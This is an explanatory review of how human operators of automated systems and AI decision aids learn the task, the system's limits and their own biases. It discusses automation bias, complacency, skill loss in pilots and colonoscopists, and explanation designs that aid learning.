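# How operators learn an AI system's limits and their own decision biases

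## What must a person who supervises an automated system learn?

Supervisory control is work in which a machine performs a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. Pilots do it for much of a flight, staff in power-grid control rooms do it around the clock, and drivers do it in cars that steer themselves on motorways. Clinicians are in a related position when software warns them about a prescription or marks a spot on a scan. Such software is a decision aid, which advises a person but leaves the decision to them. Here, "operator" means anyone in these jobs.

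An operator needs to know how the process works, when the automation becomes unreliable, and how their own judgement tends to fail. Some of this becomes harder to learn as the automation improves.

In a plant that makes chemicals in batches, temperature and pressure have to follow a set course over several hours, and an automatic controller works the valves to keep them on it. The operator chooses the recipe, enters the target values, watches the batch and takes over if the controller can't keep it on course. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) described such arrangements as two loops. In the lower loop, a computer reads the sensors and adjusts the process. In the upper loop, a person instructs that computer and reads the information it returns.

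Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated essay, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. In the batch plant, planning includes deciding in advance what to do if the reaction runs hot, and programming means entering the targets. Diagnosing means working out whether an odd temperature comes from the reaction, the sensor or the controller. Learning from experience helps with the other five, since an operator who has twice dealt with a sticking valve will plan for it the next time. But the operator needs experience worth learning from, and automation tends to take it away.

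### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can expand the difficulties with human operators that designers hoped to eliminate. In her account, a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of jobs. The work is mostly monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

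An operator who takes over from an automatic controller needs manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while novices make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has long been watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when taking over. Something is probably also wrong with the process at that moment, so it needs unusual actions, and the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

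Diagnosis also suffers without practice. Bainbridge held that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. They retain little from classroom theory without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over immediately from an automatic controller must act on minimal information.

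Bainbridge cited vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If designers installed the computer because it can weigh more variables than a person, and do so faster, then no person can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

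Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators also seem to miss controlling the process by hand. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

Her five-page paper presents an argument and other people's findings, with no experiment of her own and no figures for how quickly any of these skills fade. She also described situations where the argument has less force. Frequent alarms give operators practice during normal work. The system can shut itself down where stopping the process is simple and cheap, and only an automatic response will work where a failure unfolds within seconds. The difficulty is greatest for processes that cannot be stopped and that somebody must therefore keep stable, such as an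 aircraft in flight.

### The task, the system's limits and oneself

Suppose the out-of-practice operator takes over the batch, makes an adjustment, and sees the temperature swing the wrong way. Either the plant is faulty or the operator has misjudged the adjustment, and Bainbridge pointed out that it is hard to tell which. To find out, the operator needs to know how this reaction normally responds (the task), whether the controller handles such conditions badly and may have left the batch in a poor state (the system's limits), and how much their own skill has declined since they last did this by hand (the self).

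A person can understand the task, the system's limits or their own biases without understanding the other two. A radiologist with twenty years' practice knows how to read images but, at first, not where a new image-reading program fails. The engineer who built the program may know where it fails but not how to read the images. Neither learns from that expertise how readily they defer to a confident recommendation. Each kind of knowledge also requires different evidence. Operators get feedback on the task as they practise it, because the process responds to every adjustment. They can learn a reliable system's limits only from its rare failures, and only if they notice them. To find their own biases, they need to compare many of their past decisions with the outcomes, and few jobs give them the chance.

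AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic management, uses a similar division with one addition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the operator's knowledge as a set of mental models, which a person uses to predict how something will behave. These models cover the environment, the AI, the self, and collaboration between people, meaning how different people's decisions affect one another.

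Their example is GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a power-grid control room. Grid operators have to prevent congestion, in which overloaded lines can set off cascading failures and, in the worst case, a large blackout. GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers several plans with different trade-offs between network security and the complexity of the plan. The operators choose and carry out the actions themselves. Their model of the environment covers how an action changes the flow of power. Their model of the AI should include the fact that the first version of the tool covers a restricted area and only some kinds of action, so the list may leave out a good plan. An operator's model of the self might include a habit of picking the familiar plan. The model of collaboration matters because several people run the grid together, and one person's remedy can cause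 a problem for a colleague.

The scheme is a design framework with only conceptual support. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared it with GridOptions on paper and noted what the tool lacked, but they ran no experiment with operators. Their work therefore does not show that people keep four separate mental models, or that improving one of them improves decisions. They say the current tool supports decision-making but does not directly address learning or trust, and the four forms of interface support they propose (transparency, exploration, animation and mirroring) remain largely proposals for that tool. Mental models have also long been hard to measure. Sheridan called methods of inferring them "very primitive" and conceded that some might think it impossible. Researchers can more easily observe how often operators check a system and whether they follow it when it is wrong.

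### Complacency, automation bias and trust

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), most definitions also require that the lack of checking leads to performance failures. For example, a clinician near the end of a busy shift, whose software has been right all week, might stop looking closely at the scans it marks as normal. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift.

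The definition requires a judgement about how much checking would have been enough, and for a system that almost never fails the right amount may be small. Researchers have often avoided this question by counting the failures that people miss or catch too late. But an operator who checks at a sensible rate will still miss some failures, so the count doesn't show whether they checked enough.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied it in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and divided the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the system's incorrect advice.

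An experiment on prescribing shows both omission and commission errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one medicine that would be dangerous for that patient. Three cases had no alerts, three had correct alerts, and three had faulty software that gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with the faulty software. The additional misses with the faulty software are omission errors of the kind expected from automation bias. The students also made commission errors, withholding a safe medicine in 64.3% of cases when a false alert flagged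 it, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

The students had a drug reference a click away, and the experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check. This general warning clearly had little effect. The size of the effect is less certain, though, because the students had hardly any training on such systems, and the software was wrong in half of the cases where it gave alerts, far more often than its description as "highly accurate" suggested. The silence and the false alarm also always came together, so some students may have stopped searching because they believed they had already found the error.

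Complacency concerns how much people watch, while automation bias concerns what they do with a cue once they have it. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. It reports that both occur in novices and experts, and that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. Lyell and colleagues found automation bias in people with a single task, and interruptions and more complex cases made no difference to it. They also mention earlier experiments in which some participants looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, a result that is hard to explain as a failure to check.

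Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and trust is only one influence on it. An operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency towards complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for low scorers. So a trusting disposition is a poor predictor of who will fail to check.

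Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of too much trust. After its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little, so they rejected them and lost much of the benefit. A well-calibrated grid operator would readily accept a tool's plans in conditions where it has done well and check them line by line where it has not.

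That last example depends on two further properties that Lee and See describe. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. An operator whose trust is right on average but the same in all conditions will check too much on easy days and too little on hard ones, so operators need to know more than a system's overall reliability to know its limits.

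Sheridan drew a related distinction mathematically, between knowledge and calibration. He measured a person's knowledge by how specific their expectations are. With *n* possible states of the world, knowledge is log₂ *n* minus the entropy of the person's expectations, which measures how spread out they are. Someone who is certain which of four states holds has 2 bits of knowledge, even if they are wrong. One measure he offered for calibration is relative entropy, the sum over all states of *q* log(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the probability the person assigns to a state and *q* is its true probability. It is zero when the two match for every state.

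An operator can have more knowledge, in this sense, and yet be more miscalibrated, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a decision aid is right 90% of the time. An operator who expects 99% has 0.92 bits of knowledge about whether the next answer will be right, and a miscalibration of 0.21 bits. An operator who expects 99.9% has 0.99 bits of knowledge and a miscalibration of 0.53 bits. One who thinks that the aid cannot be wrong has an infinite miscalibration. Sheridan thought this result sensible, because a person who reasons by Bayes' rule and starts from a probability of zero will never move away from it, whatever the evidence. Experience can therefore correct an operator's low estimate of the chance of failure, but not if the operator does not consider failure possible at all.

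### Why a trained model's limits are harder to learn

An operator can work out the limits of rule-based automation from its documented rules. If an alarm sounds when the pressure passes a fixed value, an engineer chose that value and the manual gives it, so the operator can work out that the alarm will miss, for example, a slow leak that never raises the pressure that far. The documentation for a trained model contains no such rule, because its developers fitted it to examples and which cases it gets wrong is a by-product of the fitting. They can test the model and publish how often it is right, but an operator cannot tell from that average which cases it gets wrong. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list measures of uncertainty, robustness and reliability among the things still needed for GridOptions, so even a careful operator of that tool has little to look up.

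The boundary can also shift when the data change. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, an unchanged model can become less reliable. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, but trained models often do not. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system, given an input unlike its training data, may confidently predict a low risk of cancer, and a busy clinician may not question it. The clinician then learns nothing about the system's limit, at least until the patient returns.

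The difference between AI and older automation is one of degree. Large rule-based systems also have modes that interact in ways no single operator has in mind, and the crew of the *Royal Majesty* failed to question conventional automation. But when the rules are written down, someone who makes the effort can usually trace afterwards why the system acted as it did, and the explanation stays valid until somebody changes the rules.

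Retraining a model can make what an operator has learned about its weaknesses out of date. Some old weaknesses disappear and new ones may appear elsewhere, even if the average score goes up. A radiologist who has learned over a year to double-check the program on one type of image may keep doing so when it is no longer necessary, and check too little where the program has become less reliable. An operator who doesn't know that the model has changed has no reason to relearn its weaknesses. This risk follows from how developers build such models, but how often it affects operators in practice is an empirical question.

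## How do operators learn the task when automation does most of it?

Suppose the temperature in a batch plant starts to climb faster than usual. An operator who knows the task notices the change, suspects a sticking cooling valve, and works out that the batch will pass its safe limit in about ten minutes. The operator also knows the available remedies, and that cutting the feed will slow the reaction sooner than opening a second valve. Knowing the task therefore means recognizing cues, understanding cause and effect, predicting what will happen next, and knowing which actions are available. Researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness", and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. An operator who misses a cue will usually also misjudge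 the cause of the problem and what will happen next.

People who control a process by hand practise all of this with every adjustment. People who watch an automatic controller see less, and some of what they see is misleading. A good controller opens the cooling valve just far enough to cancel each rise in heat. The watcher sees the valve move while the temperature stays constant, and could reasonably conclude that the valve has little effect. To find out what the valve does, someone has to move it when the controller would not.

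Monitoring also demands less thought than manual control. Gouraud and colleagues say that manual control involves planning, choosing a response and carrying it out, while monitoring only requires operators to scan the displays and compare them with what they already know. An operator can therefore spend years monitoring without making any decisions.

### Learning by controlling and learning by watching

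Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested whether people who have controlled a system are better at noticing when it fails. Their earlier conference paper, *The Internal Model*, gives more detail on the design of what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, all male university students, either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target on a screen or watched a simulated autopilot do it.

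The joystick normally controlled a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration. About five times in each two-and-a-half-minute trial, the experimenters made it control almost only acceleration, so whoever was steering had to act well ahead of time to stay on the target. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed this "failure".

The students worked in three groups for six days. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then monitored the autopilot for three. Another did the reverse, and the third monitored for all six days. In the first three days, the students who controlled the cursor detected the failures faster and more accurately than those who monitored.

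After the switch, students who had first controlled the cursor were better monitors than students who began by monitoring. Students who monitored for all six days did no better in the last three than beginners. Students who had monitored before they took control had a small advantage on their first day of control, but it was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second day.

So the students learned something from controlling that helped them when watching, but little from watching that helped with either task. Kessel and Wickens attributed this mainly to the feel of the controls, since a person's hand starts to move differently when the system changes. That explanation is doubtful. According to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, the same researchers later found that people detected failures just as well with a joystick that offered no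 resistance as with one that did. (People can still feel the position of their hand on a loose joystick, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.) Kessel and Wickens also mentioned that someone in control can test a suspicion by nudging the system to see how it responds, and a loose joystick would not interfere with that.

An experiment with professional pilots seems to contradict them. Gawron describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, sometimes flying by hand and sometimes with automation handling the sideways movement, the vertical movement or both. The pilots took longer to notice failures in the part they were flying by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps a person notice a failure if it provides cues to the failure and leaves the person enough attention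 to use them. Landing in zero visibility may not leave enough attention, though following a cursor probably does.

Ephrath and Curry varied what pilots were doing when the failure occurred, while the switch in Kessel and Wickens's experiment tested the effect of what people had done on earlier days. Professional pilots have all flown by hand, so even those who were monitoring already had the experience that helped the students. The two results are compatible if people learn a task best by controlling it and, once they have learned it, detect failures best by monitoring when the work is heavy.

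The evidence that controlling first helps comes from small groups who spent a few days on a laboratory task. It does not show how long the benefit lasts, and controlling a cursor involves far fewer variables than running a real plant. Doing the task rather than watching may also help with diagnosis. Gawron reports an experiment from 2000 in which 30 maritime students dealt with faults on a simulated ship system. Some had to enter readings before the software gave its advice, while for others the software made the whole diagnosis. The advice was identical, but the students with the fully automatic version took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed the software, the students who had been entering readings worked through the faults more methodically.

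### Theory and procedures

If operators cannot practise every fault, they could instead learn how the process works, so that they can reason through faults they have never met. Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, tested this with PLANT, a computer simulation in which fluid flows through a series of tanks connected by valves. The operator tries to keep production high while valves and other parts fail.

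All four groups received minimal instructions. One received nothing more, one also learned procedures for running the plant, one also learned the principles that govern it, and one learned both. A procedure might be to open a particular valve when a tank gets too full. A principle might be that closing a valve raises the level upstream and lowers it downstream, and the operator would have to work out what to do from that.

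A written test at the end showed that the groups differed in what they knew. But the instruction had no effect on how much they produced or on how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, where theory should have helped most. The groups that had learned procedures did run the plant more steadily.

The written test suggests that the students of theory had learned the principles but could not use them, at least while they also had to keep the plant running. This agrees with Bainbridge's view that classroom theory does little without practical exercises. It is weaker evidence that theory is useless, because the experiment used one artificial plant and may have missed a modest effect. People who have practised applying the principles to a series of faults might do better than people who have only learned them, but Morris and Rouse's comparison of instructions does not settle that.

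### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Even an operator who has learned the task thoroughly may lose the skill once automation takes over, and some parts of the skill fade faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures, their sense of where the aircraft was and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

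Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all said they had trained extensively in flying by hand and navigating with radio beacons. Only two still practised, even sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) off. None still practised navigating by beacons alone.

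The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, they strayed from their assigned speed and altitude somewhat more often when flying by hand than when using the autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they combined manual and automatic control. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 when they did everything themselves. Similar errors during the arrival led Casner and colleagues to suspect that pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot.

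Navigation was much worse. The experimenters took away the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and asked the pilots to use radio beacons instead. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment, and 15 reached the beacon. After that, seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, six flew the wrong heading away from it, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the experimenters counted. The pilots evidently still knew how to work the radios, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

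The experimenters also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | What happened |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

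Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not respond correctly. At the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose, which is part of the remedy, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots triggered the warning between four and 13 times before they resolved the problem.

Casner and colleagues thought that pilots could keep these mental skills by actively following the automation, for example by checking the computer's calculations, but could lose them if they let their minds drift. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

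The correlation is suggestive, but it comes from 16 volunteers and has other possible explanations. A pilot who is less conscientious, or more tired that day, might daydream more and navigate worse without having lost any skill through automation. The study also did not test the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group that had flown without automation. Based on the pilots' accounts of their early training, they were probably once better at this, but the experiment cannot show how much better or when the decline began.

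### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A study of colonoscopy does include a measurement from before doctors started using the automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. Some clinics now use AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

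In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the software switched on or off automatically by date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with an average of 27.6 years in the job and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

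Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and included more men, which would raise it. Adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the introduction of AI.

The study cannot establish that AI caused the drop. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and it had no comparison group of clinics that carried on as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. Comparing two three-month periods in one country does little to rule them out.

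Even if AI did cause the drop, a change in how the doctors searched seems more plausible to me than forgetting. In the later period, 47% of the examinations in the records were still unaided, so the doctors kept practising. Under those conditions, experts seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months, particularly when Mengelkoch and colleagues' trainees kept their basic instrument-reading skills through four months without practice.

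The replies to the study focus on this question. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may shift their attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They called this skill reallocation and did not think it harmful in itself, provided that hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. If attention had moved to the more dangerous growths, detection of advanced adenomas should not have fallen, and it didn't. Doctors found 0.062 per examination before exposure to the AI and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the data are also compatible with a rise or fall of nearly half.

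Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried in a letter printed beside the one from van de Sande and colleagues. They pointed to a 2022 eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when AI was on, and they took this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. Such a habit could carry over to days without AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real. They also noted that trials of AI usually compare aided with unaided examinations, so if exposure to AI makes doctors worse at the unaided ones, the trials will exaggerate its benefit.

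Other work points the opposite way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work. But the study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily have produced this result. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal".

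### Whether operators notice the loss

An operator may not notice a skill fading, because the automation keeps the overall result good. When the software marks a polyp, the doctor cannot tell afterwards whether they would have seen it without help. Unaided work gives better evidence, but there may be too little of it to reveal a decline. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 unaided examinations each in the later period. At the old rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. Such a count often varies by two or three by chance, so doctors could not have reliably detected the decline from their own experience.

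Operators could plausibly lose skill without noticing, especially where feedback is slow and each person handles few cases. Direct evidence would require operators to estimate their own skill before a test, and neither the pilots nor the colonoscopists did so. The pilots knew they were out of practice. Three of them announced that they had reached the point for abandoning the approach when they were at least three nautical miles away from it. They were unaware of that error as they made it, but this doesn't show that they were unaware of a decline in their skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommended that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline across a group of doctors.

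### Manual practice, refreshers and simulators

The most direct remedy is to have operators do the task themselves from time to time, but the practice has to include the part that the automation normally does. Casner and colleagues doubted that steering by hand by following the flight director keeps a pilot's instrument-reading sharp, because the display already shows which way to steer. A pilot who flies by hand along a route on the computer's map also gets no practice in keeping track of position, which gave the 16 pilots the most trouble.

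In medicine, the equivalent proposal is to switch the AI off at times. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, suggested that trainee surgeons should first reach their own diagnosis and plan, then see the AI's recommendation, and then explain what it added and where it might be wrong. They also proposed periodic assessments without AI. The paper is an editorial, and no trial supports its proposals. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, time without it is not enough to prevent one. Deliberate practice with feedback on what the doctor missed might work better than ordinary work without AI.

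How often operators need a refresher depends on the skill. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that well-learned hand-eye skills need only occasional practice, but that mental skills need more frequent practice, however well people first learned them. Four months without practice was already too long for their trainees. That interval does not apply to every job. A 2011 anaesthesia study by Boet and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues cite, reported that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. An employer would have to test its own operators at different intervals to find the right one.

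Simulators let operators practise faults that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the real system. For navigation and diagnosis, Casner and colleagues thought fairly simple computer-based simulators might be enough. The choice of scenarios may matter more than the realism. Seven of their 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, and those pilots handled the three faults no better than the others. One possible reason is that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn the response to each but not how to work out what has gone wrong. Varying the faults, and not announcing them in advance, would give pilots practice in diagnosis as well.

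Operators could also stay in practice during normal work by predicting what the automation will do next and checking its calculations. This requires few extra resources and would exercise projection, which passive watching does not. But operators would have to keep their attention on a system that seldom fails, and Casner and colleagues themselves questioned whether training can improve people's ability to do that.

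## Can a decision aid be designed so that people learn the task from it?

Manual practice and simulators take time away from normal work, so it would be convenient if operators could learn the task by using the decision aid. Learning something as a by-product of doing a job is called incidental learning. A junior doctor who asks a colleague about one patient may remember the reasoning for the next, and an aid could supply such reasoning with every case. But the more of the work the aid does, the less the person has to think. Teachers face the same problem when they decide how much to help a pupil, and educational researchers call it the assistance dilemma (*AI Assistants Overassist*, 2026).

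### Explanations with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports a series of online experiments that compared what people learned from different kinds of AI advice. The participants, who were unpaid volunteers and paid crowd workers, chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each answer depended on a single fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants answered three questions about each of eight facts. The first tested whether they already knew the fact, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested whether they had learned it.

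The AI was a simulated "Meal Assistant". In the first experiment, it recommended and explained an answer before participants chose. In the second, participants chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation, such as a sentence about avocados and fat, and had to work out which meal it favoured. For comparison, every participant also answered some questions without AI. After some of these they found out only whether they were right, and after others they also read an explanation.

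The scores below show how much of the possible improvement people achieved. Someone who rises from 50% to 75% correct has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. (If performance falls, the score is the loss divided by the starting level, with a minus sign.)

| Help from the AI | Participants | Improvement while helped | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
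|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while it was available. Only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than feedback alone did, and a repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina had expected this because of research on navigation. In a 2018 experiment by Dey, Karahalios and Fu, people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also saw turn arrows, and learned more about the area.

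The proposed mechanism is that people process an explanation properly only if they need it to reach the answer. With a recommendation on the screen, they can skip the explanation and still answer correctly. But participants in the second experiment reached their own conclusion first and still learned nothing extra. Gajos and Mamykina suggested that they then simply accepted or rejected the recommended answer. If so, people have to use the explanation to make their decision, and deciding for themselves is not enough.

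But participants also learned well from explanations given after their answer, as long as they also got definite feedback. They may have paid more attention to a verdict on their answer than to the opinion of an assistant they had been told was sometimes wrong. The experiments cannot separate these possibilities. The experiments also never compared the three kinds of AI advice within one group of people, only each kind with the same two conditions without AI.

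The Meal Assistant was always right, so the experiments do not show what people learn from a wrong explanation. They also tested only immediate learning, and the decisions had no consequences. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanation-only design (0.388) than people who don't (0.255), so if an employer introduced it, the operators who were already inclined to learn might benefit most.

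### Explanations that address a likely mistake

An employer may not want to withhold the aid's recommendation, especially if the aid is usually better than the person. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. A clinician who asks why the aid suggests medicine A often means "why A and not B?", where B is the medicine they had in mind. A contrastive explanation answers that question by covering only the differences between A and B, while an ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of A.

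To explain why it recommends A rather than B, the aid needs a prediction of B, the option the person would otherwise choose. Buçinca and colleagues based this prediction on other people's choices. Participants had to pick the best of seven kinds of exercise for an invented person. One such person, Natalie, is 62, not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Most people would pick resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates.

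The system scored each exercise as the sum of *wᵢgᵢ*, where *gᵢ* is how well the exercise suits the person on consideration *i* and *wᵢ* is the weight of that consideration. The researchers estimated one set of weights from an expert's choices and another from lay people's choices. The system used the lay weights to predict the tempting wrong answer, then used the expert's weights to calculate *wᵢ*(*gᵢ* for pilates − *gᵢ* for resistance training) for each consideration. The result was positive for flexibility and negative for muscle. A language model turned this into an explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

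The 628 participants, all crowd workers in the United States, answered five questions alone, then 14 with one of the designs, then five more alone. The percentages below are for the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

| Design | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---:|
| No AI | 32% |
| Recommendation with ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% |
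| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |

People learned more from the contrast with a predicted mistake than from the ordinary explanation, and they were about as accurate with either while they had the AI's help (56% against 58%). So people can learn from an aid that also gives them the answer. It is less clear that they learned because the explanation addressed their own misconception. If that were the reason, a contrast with the person's actual choice should have worked best, but it did not reliably beat the ordinary explanation. The advantage of a predicted mistake over a random alternative could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

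Better learning did not make people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. The AI was wrong in about four of the 14 cases, and participants followed it in 58% of those, whether they saw an ordinary explanation or one that contrasted the AI's answer with a predicted mistake. One reason may be that the alternative on the screen was also wrong in those cases, so people who compared the two saw no correct option. As in the meal experiments, nobody tested how much people remembered later.

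### Tests with professionals and trainees

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive explanations with four experienced ship's officers in a simulator. The explanations appeared on the display of a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels. The display compared the proposed manoeuvre with keeping to the original route and with one other option, such as a turn to port. For each comparison, it showed the consideration on which the proposal had the greatest advantage, such as how far apart the ships would pass. Each officer judged four encounters. Their responses suggested that the explanations helped them understand the system's objectives, especially when several vessels were involved, but could also add to their workload.

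That result is about understanding the system, and it rests on the opinions of four people. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied software that acts on explicit beliefs and goals, reported that contrastive explanations increased people's trust and their own estimates of how well they understood the software. Such estimates are a poor substitute for a test of skill. In the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned.

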